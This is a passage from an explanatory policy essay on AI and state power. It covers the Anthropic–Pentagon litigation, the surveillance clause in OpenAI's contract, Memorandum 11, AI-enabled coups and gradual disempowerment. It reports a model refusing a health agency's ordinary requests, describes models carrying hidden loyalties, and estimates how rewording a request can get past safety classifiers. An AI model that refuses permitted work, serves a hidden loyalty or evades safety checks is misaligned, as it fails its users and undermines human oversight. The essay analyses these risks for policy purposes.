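The D.C. Circuit's September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerned only the 2018 law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces its restrictions in an "honest and upfront" way isn't the sort of danger the law was written to address.

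The majority's worry has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The military would reasonably want to avoid a similar refusal during a battle, but it was using Claude Gov, which Anthropic had tailored to government work.

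The government's other argument was weaker. In May it told the appeals court that Anthropic might shut off its models at any time because of its "ideological" views (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). But Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The government then argued that the company might secretly train its moral views into a model before delivering it. Any vendor could do that, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it.

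Both main rulings could stand, because they concern different laws. Under them, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the wider ban on Anthropic's dealings with other agencies and with contractors is unlawful. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into "one that presumptively reaches every government contractor" (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, 2026).

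The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower purpose. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the full court is willing to intervene, but judging how likely it is to do so here also requires knowing how many similar rulings it has let stand.

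If the September ruling stands, other vendors have reason to be careful about openly limiting how the military may use their products, because they could face the same treatment as a company suspected of sabotage. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply-chain risk.

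Anthropic could sue because it had lost business, and both courts ruled on how the government had treated the company, not on whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A citizen who wanted a ruling on the surveillance itself would face the same obstacle as the challengers of 2013.

### Reading the OpenAI agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was rushed and announced changes on 2 March after a public backlash. OpenAI said the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI work, including Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*.

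The new clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and names several, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It then forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, examines this wording closely in *Military AI Policy by Contract*.

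The opening words could reinforce the ban, so that the Pentagon must obey both the law and the clause, or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman leans towards a version of the second reading, because the agreement defines its limits by reference to laws and Pentagon policies that the Pentagon itself interprets. Anthropic had wanted bans that applied regardless of those laws and policies. If a Pentagon lawyer concludes that a new kind of search is legal, the kind of ban Anthropic wanted would still forbid it, but OpenAI's might not.

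The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. The agreement's published parts don't define domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that information about Americans was only a by-product of some other task.

| Request | What the model returns | Does the clause forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Track this American journalist's phone | One American's movements | Yes, unless some law allows it and the opening words limit the ban |
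| List everyone these 500 foreign suspects wrote to last year | 20,000 names, 3,000 of them American | Unclear, because the Americans are a foreseeable result but not the aim |
| Find unusual gatherings near military bases worldwide | Some protests in American cities | Unclear, for the same reason |

(The requests and numbers are invented.) In Tillipman's view, the gap could be closed either by a definition that covers such foreseeable results or by procedures that apply whenever they occur.

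The amendment's second sentence helps more than its first. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Pentagon "understands" the limit to forbid "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This covers the purchases from data brokers that agencies regard as legal. The word "deliberate" leaves the same gap as "intentionally", but an official who bought Americans' location data to follow them would have trouble claiming that the tracking was unintentional. Altman also said that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA couldn't use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

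Outsiders can read only the parts of OpenAI's Pentagon contract that the company published or the government released. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the text of the "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's 27 February contract is entirely blacked out. The documents released on Google and xAI have no such section, but the government hasn't yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may well have one.

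Another document described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a Pentagon draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final version. The Pentagon says that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase, and OpenAI's account is plausible. Even so, the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse, and in the February contract the text under the same heading is redacted. A newspaper had to go to court to learn this much, and the government's lawyer was unsure which document was in force.

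### Rules made by contract

Tillipman calls this way of governing "regulation by contract". Unlike a law, which legislators debate in public and which binds every agency and vendor, a contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it whenever they agree. The surveillance clause changed within days because employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter, users boycotted ChatGPT, and Altman posted new wording on social media. The pressure improved the clause, but the parties could later weaken it without anyone outside noticing.

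Many of these deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form of contract that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. They fall outside the standard federal procurement rules and the usual law on contract disputes, so the vendor has only the rights it negotiated. If the model reaches soldiers through an integrator such as Palantir, the limits on its use may instead be in a private agreement between the integrator and the vendor.

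Even a well-drafted contractual limit may have little effect while a dispute lasts. Under a standard federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government must usually keep working and seek compensation afterwards. Suppose an agency breaches its contract by scanning the purchased records of 2 million people a month, a different group each month. The vendor finds out after five months and files a claim, which takes 18 months to resolve. By then the agency has scanned 46 million people's records. The vendor may receive some money, but the people whose records were scanned will probably receive nothing.

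A vendor could threaten to end the contract, but ending it would withdraw the whole system to stop one use, and the government might not allow it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

The same approach may spread to civilian agencies. The General Services Administration has proposed a clause that would require vendors to allow their AI systems to be used for any lawful government purpose. It would also bar those systems from refusing analyses because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

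### What a technical safeguard can enforce

Unlike a lawsuit, a technical safeguard can stop a use before it happens. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud and says it keeps control of what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers (programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses) and cleared staff who monitor the system. If OpenAI can update the classifiers and block requests, it can learn of some uses and stop them. Anthropic could do neither with Claude Gov, because the company couldn't see the risk scores that the model's monitoring tool gave each prompt, and the tool couldn't block anything.

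A classifier works better against mass abuse than against a single act. If it blocks 90% of forbidden requests, and each rewording gets an independent result, an official who tries ten wordings has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through. If an official instead wants to profile ten million people and sends one request for each, the classifier would block about nine million requests and leave an obvious trail. A classifier is therefore suited to enforcing a limit on mass surveillance, but not a limit on autonomous weapons, where one request may be enough to kill someone.

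A classifier also can't detect the purpose of a request. A request to find a particular phone in location records may come from a rescue team or from an official pursuing a critic. A vendor that makes its classifier stricter will block more requests of both kinds, and the public health agency's trouble with Claude shows that useful work does get blocked.

The Pentagon can also decline to buy models with strong safeguards. Hegseth's January policy told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which could cover classifiers as well as contract terms. Altman told his staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to use "even if our safety stack annoys them". He assumed that a rival, probably xAI, would promise to do whatever the government wanted. He also told staff that they don't get to make operational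 decisions.

OpenAI's contract may give the company another way to learn how the military uses its models. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in the field. These engineers would see far more than Anthropic could. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know when asked whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. But engineers with security clearances can't tell the public what they see, and OpenAI earns money from the work.

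### Memorandum 11

President Trump set out the rules that now govern these deals in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on 5 June 2026. Its four headings are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

The White House blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gave the defense secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies.

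The memorandum bars outside parties from having the power to block, disable, degrade or materially modify a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It's unclear how this affects OpenAI's safety stack, because the quoted condition could apply to the whole list or only to modifications. If it applies only to modifications, a classifier that can block a mission would seem to break the rule. If it applies to the whole list, vendors could keep such a classifier, and with it some power to stop a use, but only for as long as the government approved.

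Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, including companies that work only as subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year, for instance if a mission can't proceed without the company. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the four headings into contract terms. The memorandum doesn't define "a pattern of conduct" or specify whether an agency can renew a waiver.

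Its protections for citizens are broad. It forbids national security agencies to use AI to conduct unlawful surveillance, censor speech or embed ideological bias, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. In principle, an agency would have to drop a company that repeatedly helped with unlawful surveillance, but the agency making that decision might be the same one that had asked for the surveillance.

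There are far fewer mechanisms for enforcing these protections than for removing vendors. Agency heads must report each waiver within 30 days to two of the president's advisers, but not to Congress. The memorandum calls for a policy on how agencies govern and report their use of AI, which may add some checks. It also calls for a classified annex, and it creates no outside reviewer and no right that anyone can enforce in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, concludes that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

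The memorandum gives people who report to the president the power to learn how AI systems are used, judge that use and stop it. The White House justifies this by tracing public trust in the military to an unbroken chain of accountability that runs from the democratic process through civilian leaders to the troops. But voters can't punish a president for surveillance they never hear about, so the chain still depends on someone outside it learning of abuses.

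### Should a company be able to say no?

If a vendor can stop a government's AI system, a private company can overrule an elected government. But taking that power away from the vendor also removes a check on the government, and nothing guarantees that another will replace it.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders must decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The most troubling evidence for this charge comes from a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If missiles were ten minutes away and only an autonomous defence had a chance of stopping them, a general would have to persuade an executive who had no legal responsibility for the country's defence. A flat ban would be stricter, but the general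 would know about it years in advance and could buy something else.

Anthropic's answer is that it was deciding what to sell. Amodei wrote that the military "makes military decisions" and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. On this view, a manufacturer may refuse to certify its product for a particular use, and the customer remains free to buy from another supplier. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon do so. This defence is good as long as there is an equally good supplier, but it was weaker in February 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks.

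A vendor's refusal therefore works best as a check when the government depends on that vendor, which is also when a refusal interferes most with an elected government. Suppose each vendor has a 60% chance of refusing to support an abusive programme. A government with one vendor would be refused 60% of the time. A government with four vendors needs only one to agree, and if they decide independently, all four would refuse only about 13% of the time. The memorandum's requirement for several vendors may help the government cope with a failure, but it also weakens this check.

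Company policies can't reliably protect citizens, because companies can change them without a public vote or hearing. OpenAI banned military use of its models until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025.

Critics object to both sides' answers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies are gaining power over decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". She is just as wary of letting companies assess the risks of their own products, as the Pentagon's 2025 contracts asked them to do. Tillipman thinks the argument over whether the Pentagon or Silicon Valley should control military AI misses the main problem. In her view, Congress and the courts should settle these questions because procurement rules were never meant to.

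The critics have the better argument. The Pentagon is right that a company shouldn't have the final say on how a democracy defends itself, but its solution leaves the decision to the executive alone. Anthropic's limits were a poor substitute for law because the company couldn't see or stop violations, but the limits did force a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons that Congress hadn't settled.

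### What a law could add

Congress could write the two limits into law. They would then bind every agency and every model, including models the government trains itself, and generals would not have to call a company. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations also consider what Congress should do next.

Congress has passed or considered measures on autonomous weapons and purchased data, but none of them so far covers a general-purpose model that searches records the government already holds.

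A law on surveillance would first need a better test than the official's intention. It could, for example, require a review whenever a model's output identifies more than 100 Americans, whatever the official was looking for. An official who asked about 500 foreign suspects and received 3,000 American names would have to report the result. Officials could avoid a numerical threshold by splitting one search into 40 small ones, so the law would have to count related searches together.

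Congress would also have to be told about new uses of AI on Americans' data. The Pentagon must already notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations, and Congress could extend that duty to these uses. The committees could then question officials while a use was still small. They would need technical staff with security clearances to avoid depending on the Pentagon to explain its own system.

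Britain offers a model for stopping a use of an AI system. Under a 2016 law, a minister who wants to intercept communications needs a judge's approval before the warrant takes effect. In urgent cases the minister can act first, but a judge must review the warrant within three working days and can cancel it. Similarly, in an emergency, American officials can start some foreign intelligence surveillance at once but must apply to a court within seven days. Either arrangement would answer the Pentagon's worry about delay, because nobody outside the government could block the first response to an attack.

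Judges are better suited to overseeing surveillance than weapons, because a court can't review a missile defence system's decisions in advance. For weapons, Congress could set conditions before use, such as a minimum accuracy in independent tests, and withhold money from systems that don't meet them. The Pentagon could reasonably object that a standard written in 2027 may be out of date by 2028. Congress could address this by making the law expire every two years, as long as it also barred officials from using the law's powers after it lapsed, as they have done with Section 702.

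The president can veto any such law, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress has more leverage through the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely want to lose, but members who attach limits to it have to negotiate them alongside everything else in the bill.

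## Concentrated state power: needing fewer people

Like laws and courts, a government's own staff can stop it from abusing its power. They can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it. If AI does their work instead, that check may disappear without anyone changing a law.

### The people a ruler needs

The argument runs as follows:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to govern and to use force.
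2. Those people can refuse, delay or leak.
3. AI can do a growing share of their work.
4. AI obeys whoever controls it.
5. Few people control it.
6. A check on power therefore weakens, even if the law stays the same.

East Germany shows how many people repression used to require. Boaz Barak of OpenAI notes on the blog Windows on Theory that one percent of the population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, on top of its full-time staff. In a country of about 16 million, that is about 160,000 informants.

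Barak then imagines a tax office staffed entirely by AI, and thinks current models could do much of its work. The office's leaders could order large-scale investigations of their political enemies. A human auditor who reads the news at home may realise that everyone on this month's list has criticised the president. An AI agent that would refuse to help with political persecution may be unable to recognise it if it receives only one file at a time.

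Leaks also become less likely when fewer people are involved. Suppose a secret programme employs 1,500 people, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing it in any given year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is about 53%. If AI reduces the staff to 15, the chance falls below 1%, even if those 15 are no more loyal than the people who left. The director would probably keep the most loyal staff, which would reduce the chance further.

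### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how this could end in a seizure of power. It counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies have rarely had one, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter has to persuade enough of them to switch sides. The report identifies three ways advanced AI could remove that obstacle.

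First, an institution could replace its staff with AI that is loyal to the person in charge. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. Its engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots would then carry out some illegal orders, even though nobody intended to build an army for a coup.

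Second, an AI system could have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is a senior executive at an AI company, because the company's systems help build their successors and could pass the loyalty on. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very hard to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. It recommends that independent auditors examine models and their training data, and that armed forces use AI from several companies to develop their systems.

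Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable models. They could use these models to plan a takeover, hack military systems or design weapons, and everyone else would have only weaker models to help stop them.

Forethought's scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in such fields, and some also assume robots that can do everything a soldier does. Models have become much better at hacking since the report came out in April 2025, but no army seems to have robots that could replace its infantry, so a coup without human soldiers is still a future risk. Automating the tax office is a more immediate risk, because it requires only software and the government's existing legal powers.

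### Who gets the strongest models first

Exclusive access already exists to some extent. Forethought points out that AI companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. One of the models in Anthropic's hacking incidents was an unreleased research model. Before a release, a company's executives and some of its employees can use a model that no government, rival or newspaper has.

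An executive order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to "covered frontier models", those with the most advanced hacking abilities. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. Officials also help choose those partners. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, classified tests determine which models the framework covers, and the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

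There are good reasons for this arrangement. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software is as useful to thieves as to the bank, so it makes sense to let defenders use it first. A 30-day lead is also short, and the model's developer has had access for longer.

It is harder to judge who benefits from that lead. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by September. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered and who had access. The arrangement does little to concentrate power if hundreds of security engineers at several agencies test each model, but it resembles the exclusive access that Forethought describes if a dozen officials can use the models for whatever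 they like. The choice of partners also matters, because officials could leave out a state government or a company that had annoyed the president.

In September 2026, six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on their own internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Such controls might help prevent an executive from misusing an unreleased model, but they wouldn't restrain the government officials who receive it next.

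One remedy is to share the best models more widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists "human takeover" by whoever controls very advanced AI among the main dangers of the coming years, and recommends that many parties keep access to frontier models. But giving everyone a model that excels at hacking would also give it to criminals. Forethought suggests that when a capability is too dangerous for the public, companies should share it with auditors, the executive and the legislature. Under the June order, for instance, Congress's audit office could receive each model on the same day as the security agencies. That would remove the executive's head start over Congress without giving the model to anyone outside government.

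### Losing influence without a coup

Even if nobody plots a coup, citizens could gradually lose power over their government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens for two reasons: citizens vote, protest and sue, and the state needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. A state that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend rights, even if its rulers care little about either.

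AI could weaken the second reason. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, and software and machines did most of the work of officials and soldiers, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which depend on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their people.

This outcome can come about without anyone intending it. A government that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and a ministry that automates its paperwork can serve the public faster and at lower cost. If a ministry automates a tenth of its remaining jobs each year, about 35% of the original jobs are left after ten years. A parliament that would block a two-thirds cut made all at once might approve each of the ten smaller cuts.

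| | Coup | Backsliding | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone plan it? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| How does it happen? | A small group seizes power by force or the threat of it | An elected leader removes checks from within the system | Institutions come to need people less and less |
| Who ends up with the power? | The plotters | The leader | Perhaps nobody, if AI makes most decisions |
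| Would people notice? | At once | Often, as each check disappears | Perhaps not, because services may improve |

Norway's example weakens the oil comparison. The country earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests that a state's dependence on its citizens matters most when democratic institutions are new or already weak. Established democracies that don't weaken their courts and elections may have more time than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

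Another criticism, from *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), is that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption could fail if, for example, millions of people lost their incomes and the resulting turmoil cut off the money and electricity that new models need. But this is a better objection to the end of these scenarios, in which humanity permanently loses control, than to the beginning. If Barak is right that existing models could do much of a tax office's work, officials could lose some of their power to resist even without further improvements in AI.

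### What happened when Chinese police bought AI

The best measurements of AI's effect on political control come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied local police forces' purchases of facial recognition software. According to ScienceBlog, its data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts.

They first found that unrest led the police to buy the software, mostly in the following quarter. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

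Testing whether the software worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They compared how much favourable weather affected unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of the software with its effect in areas that had bought little.

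An increase of one standard deviation in past police purchases of software cut the effect of favourable weather on protests by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that the police had little use for footage until software could search it. AI bought by other local agencies didn't reduce unrest either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

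The estimate for software alone has a wide margin of error, from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. It also relies on news reports of unrest, which the Chinese government censors. However, Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, even though censors may treat these differently. They don't claim AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

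The staffing results are the most relevant to the argument from needed cooperation. A year after buying facial recognition, police forces hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks instead of on patrol. The software reduced the number of people the police needed to recruit, but officers still had to interpret what it found.

The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won a contract from the police after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. They also became three times as likely to start exporting, though exports were rare, at 176 deals among 7,837 companies. Still, a government that buys AI to control its own people may make it easier for other governments to do the same.

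### Six systems in six countries

Democracies use some of the same tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, looking for features that make authoritarian practices easier. Sania and colleagues expected those features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern.

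The Russian system, Sfera, lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay by showing their faces. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also arrested some former protesters ahead of big holidays, before any protest had begun. In Xinjiang, the Chinese police platform IJOP combines medical, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority, although decisions about whom to detain follow fairly simple rules. Both systems are highly centralised.

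The American case is quite different. Flock Safety is a private company whose cameras read licence plates in more than 6,000 cities. Businesses, homeowners' associations and police forces each run their own cameras, and those outside government own the data they collect. Sania and colleagues found that this fragmentation helps the system to escape oversight:

- Federal agencies can obtain data through informal arrangements with local users, which lets them avoid state laws.
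- Police must give a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague for an auditor to check.
- No single authority can switch the network off.

Oversight can fail in a central system because few people have the power to object, and in a fragmented one because nobody is clearly responsible, so centralisation alone can't explain why it fails. Breaking up a national database into a thousand local ones might make a takeover harder but everyday abuse easier to hide.

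The comparison can't show that the type of government makes no difference, because Sania and colleagues chose systems that could already support surveillance or control, and left features that might prevent abuse for later work. In one of their cases, Amsterdam tested a system for detecting welfare fraud, found that it wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens, and shut it down. Neither autocracy did anything similar, although Flock's network and Britain's facial recognition vans are also still expanding. Democracies may build much the same tools as autocracies but be somewhat better at giving them up.

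### Do officials refuse?

A sceptic could argue that AI would remove a check that rarely worked. The Stasi recruited informants and kept them for decades. Nearly all of the US Army's 1,500 domestic spies in the Vietnam era kept quiet. The NSA collected Americans' phone records for more than a decade before Edward Snowden revealed the full programme.

But the check could work when most people cooperated. In the example of the secret programme, the public would find out even if 1,499 of the 1,500 staff stayed silent. The Army's surveillance came to light in roughly this way. Christopher Pyle, a former intelligence officer, exposed it in 1970, Congress held hearings, and the Army wound the programme down. Refusal matters most in a crisis, when officials are no longer sure their colleagues will obey. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. East German forces had prepared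 to use violence but held back, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later.

The historical record therefore supports a modest version of the second premise. Officials usually comply, sometimes for years, but a few who refuse can change the outcome. A government that employs fewer people will have fewer officials who refuse.

Refusing may also be getting riskier in the United States. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes cuts in federal staff and new rules that let the administration dismiss some career officials at will. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Agencies are also under orders to adopt AI faster. Each of these changes makes the executive less dependent on people who might refuse.

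The democratic defence of the Court's approach is that voters know whom to blame if one elected president is responsible for every agency, whereas they can't vote out an official who quietly obstructs a policy they chose. Staff can also abuse their discretion, as local officials in the American South did for decades to stop Black citizens from registering to vote. An AI system that applied the law equally would have been an improvement. The argument for making leaders depend on staff cooperation is strongest when an order is illegal or secret, because voters can't punish what they don't know about.

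### Can a model refuse?

AI doesn't have to obey every order from the person who controls it. In 2025, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed "law-following AI". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal as a general duty for advanced AI agents to obey the law and refuse illegal actions, even when these would benefit the people they work for. The proposal builds on the law that governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An accountant can't commit fraud just because a client asks, which helps stop clients from profiting by getting others to break the law for them.

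Copies of one model are likely to make the same choice, so they would probably all obey an order or all refuse it. Suppose a coup requires 100 soldiers, each with a 95% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6%. If the coup instead uses 100 robots running the same model, with a 20% chance of obeying, and they all make the same choice, the chance is 20%.

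| How many must obey | Chance that enough people obey | Chance that enough robots obey |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.6% | 20% |
| Any 90 | 99% | 20% |

The robots would be a much better safeguard if the plotters could manage without ten of their soldiers. They would be much worse if a single refusal could ruin the plan, even though each robot is far less obedient than each soldier. (The table treats the soldiers' choices as independent. Real soldiers watch one another, so a few refusals can quickly become many.)

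A law-following model could replace some of the resistance that human soldiers provide, but it would be a poor substitute for a leaker, because one person out of thousands is enough to expose a secret. Engineers could build a model to report illegal orders to an inspector outside the chain of command, but few armed forces would accept a system that might report their secrets by mistake.

The model also has to work out what the law requires. Forethought asks what it should do in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal. A leader could use AI to write a convincing legal justification for a coup and show it to the robots. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that legislators didn't write existing laws with billions of AI agents in mind. It discusses whether models should accept the law as a standard for their actions, instead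 of merely trying to avoid penalties. A model that did might be less willing to look for loopholes, but it would still need to know whether the president or the court was right.

Many abuses also consist of steps that are each legal. Governments often have powers they lack the staff to use fully, so they enforce many rules only occasionally. If 30% of taxpayers have made a minor mistake, and a tax office with unlimited AI staff audits 10,000 of the president's critics, it will find grounds to penalise about 3,000 of them. Every audit and penalty could be lawful. The abuse is in choosing whom to audit, and a law-following agent that sees one file at a time would have no reason to object.

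Finally, models will be built to refuse only if someone wants them to be. The Pentagon's policy is to use models without vendor limits on lawful uses, and the government could train its own if no vendor offered one it liked. A legislature would probably have to require refusals. Forethought accepts that a determined leader might remove such rules, but argues that they would still help because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

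### Overseers with AI of their own

Courts and legislatures can use AI too. Caputo argues that governments have long faced a "capability-accountability trap". They need experts to deal with complicated problems, but judges, legislators and voters can't easily check the experts' work. Since the nineteenth century, American law has mostly responded by requiring records and procedures. AI could search huge records and pick out the assumptions that matter, which would let overseers examine the substance of a decision.

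An overseer might use a model this way to check the tax office. If opposition donors are 20% of taxpayers, a random audit of 10,000 people would include about 2,000 of them. If the model found 7,000, the overseer would have strong evidence of political selection, even if each file looked normal to the agent that handled it. People could do this analysis without AI, but a model could repeat it every day for thousands of government programmes.

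Caputo proposes three legal changes to support such oversight:

1. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
2. An update that in effect changed a rule would have to go through the same process as a change to the rule itself.
3. Courts would defer to an agency's use of AI only if the agency had audited the system to set standards.

Caputo thinks current technology is good enough for the basic version. The main obstacle is access, because even with an excellent model, a parliamentary committee can't analyse a list of audits it doesn't have. AI would help the committee far more if agencies had to send their records to the committee automatically. Intelligence agencies would resist that requirement most, and their work is where secrecy best protects abuse.

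Overseers should also avoid relying on the model they are supposed to check, because they would probably share its mistakes. A government with early access to new models would have better tools than the bodies that oversee it, at least for a while. AI can make oversight much stronger, but mainly where the law already gives overseers the information and the power to act on it.

### Democracies need capable governments too

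A government that can do very little also fails its citizens. Caputo gives the example of the American air quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number in it recently took three years, during which officials processed 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Cleaner air came later than it might have, and few citizens could have read the result. AI could sort those comments in days. A tax office with more capacity could also audit wealthy people whose returns are too complicated for its present staff. Even Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services.

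A government can have much of this capacity without giving one person control of it. Forethought recommends preventing any individual from directing enough military AI to stage a coup, for instance by requiring several senior officers to approve certain orders. The same principle could apply to the tax office. AI agents would do the audits, but a group of human reviewers would see the complete list of people chosen for audit and the reasons.

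Such reviewers could be a better safeguard than a much larger staff. In the secret programme, each of the 1,500 employees had a 1 in 2,000 chance of speaking out in a year, partly because most saw only a small piece of it. If seeing the whole list raised a reviewer's chance to 1 in 200, then 200 reviewers would have about a 63% chance of exposing an abuse within a year, compared with 53% for the 1,500 employees. This would work only if the reviewers didn't expect to lose their jobs for speaking out, so the government would have to exempt them from dismissal at will.

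## Resilience: keeping government working when the system fails

As a government gives more of its work to AI, it keeps fewer people who could do that work if the AI stopped. Resilience is the ability to keep performing essential tasks when a system is down, withdrawn, compromised or wrong. An ambulance service is resilient if ambulances still reach patients when its dispatch software is down, even if the paperwork has to wait a week.

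A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. A second vendor helps when the first has an outage, but having one won't reveal that the first has been giving wrong answers for years.

| Failure | How soon people notice | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | At once | A second system, or staff who can do the work | A contract that promises compensation |
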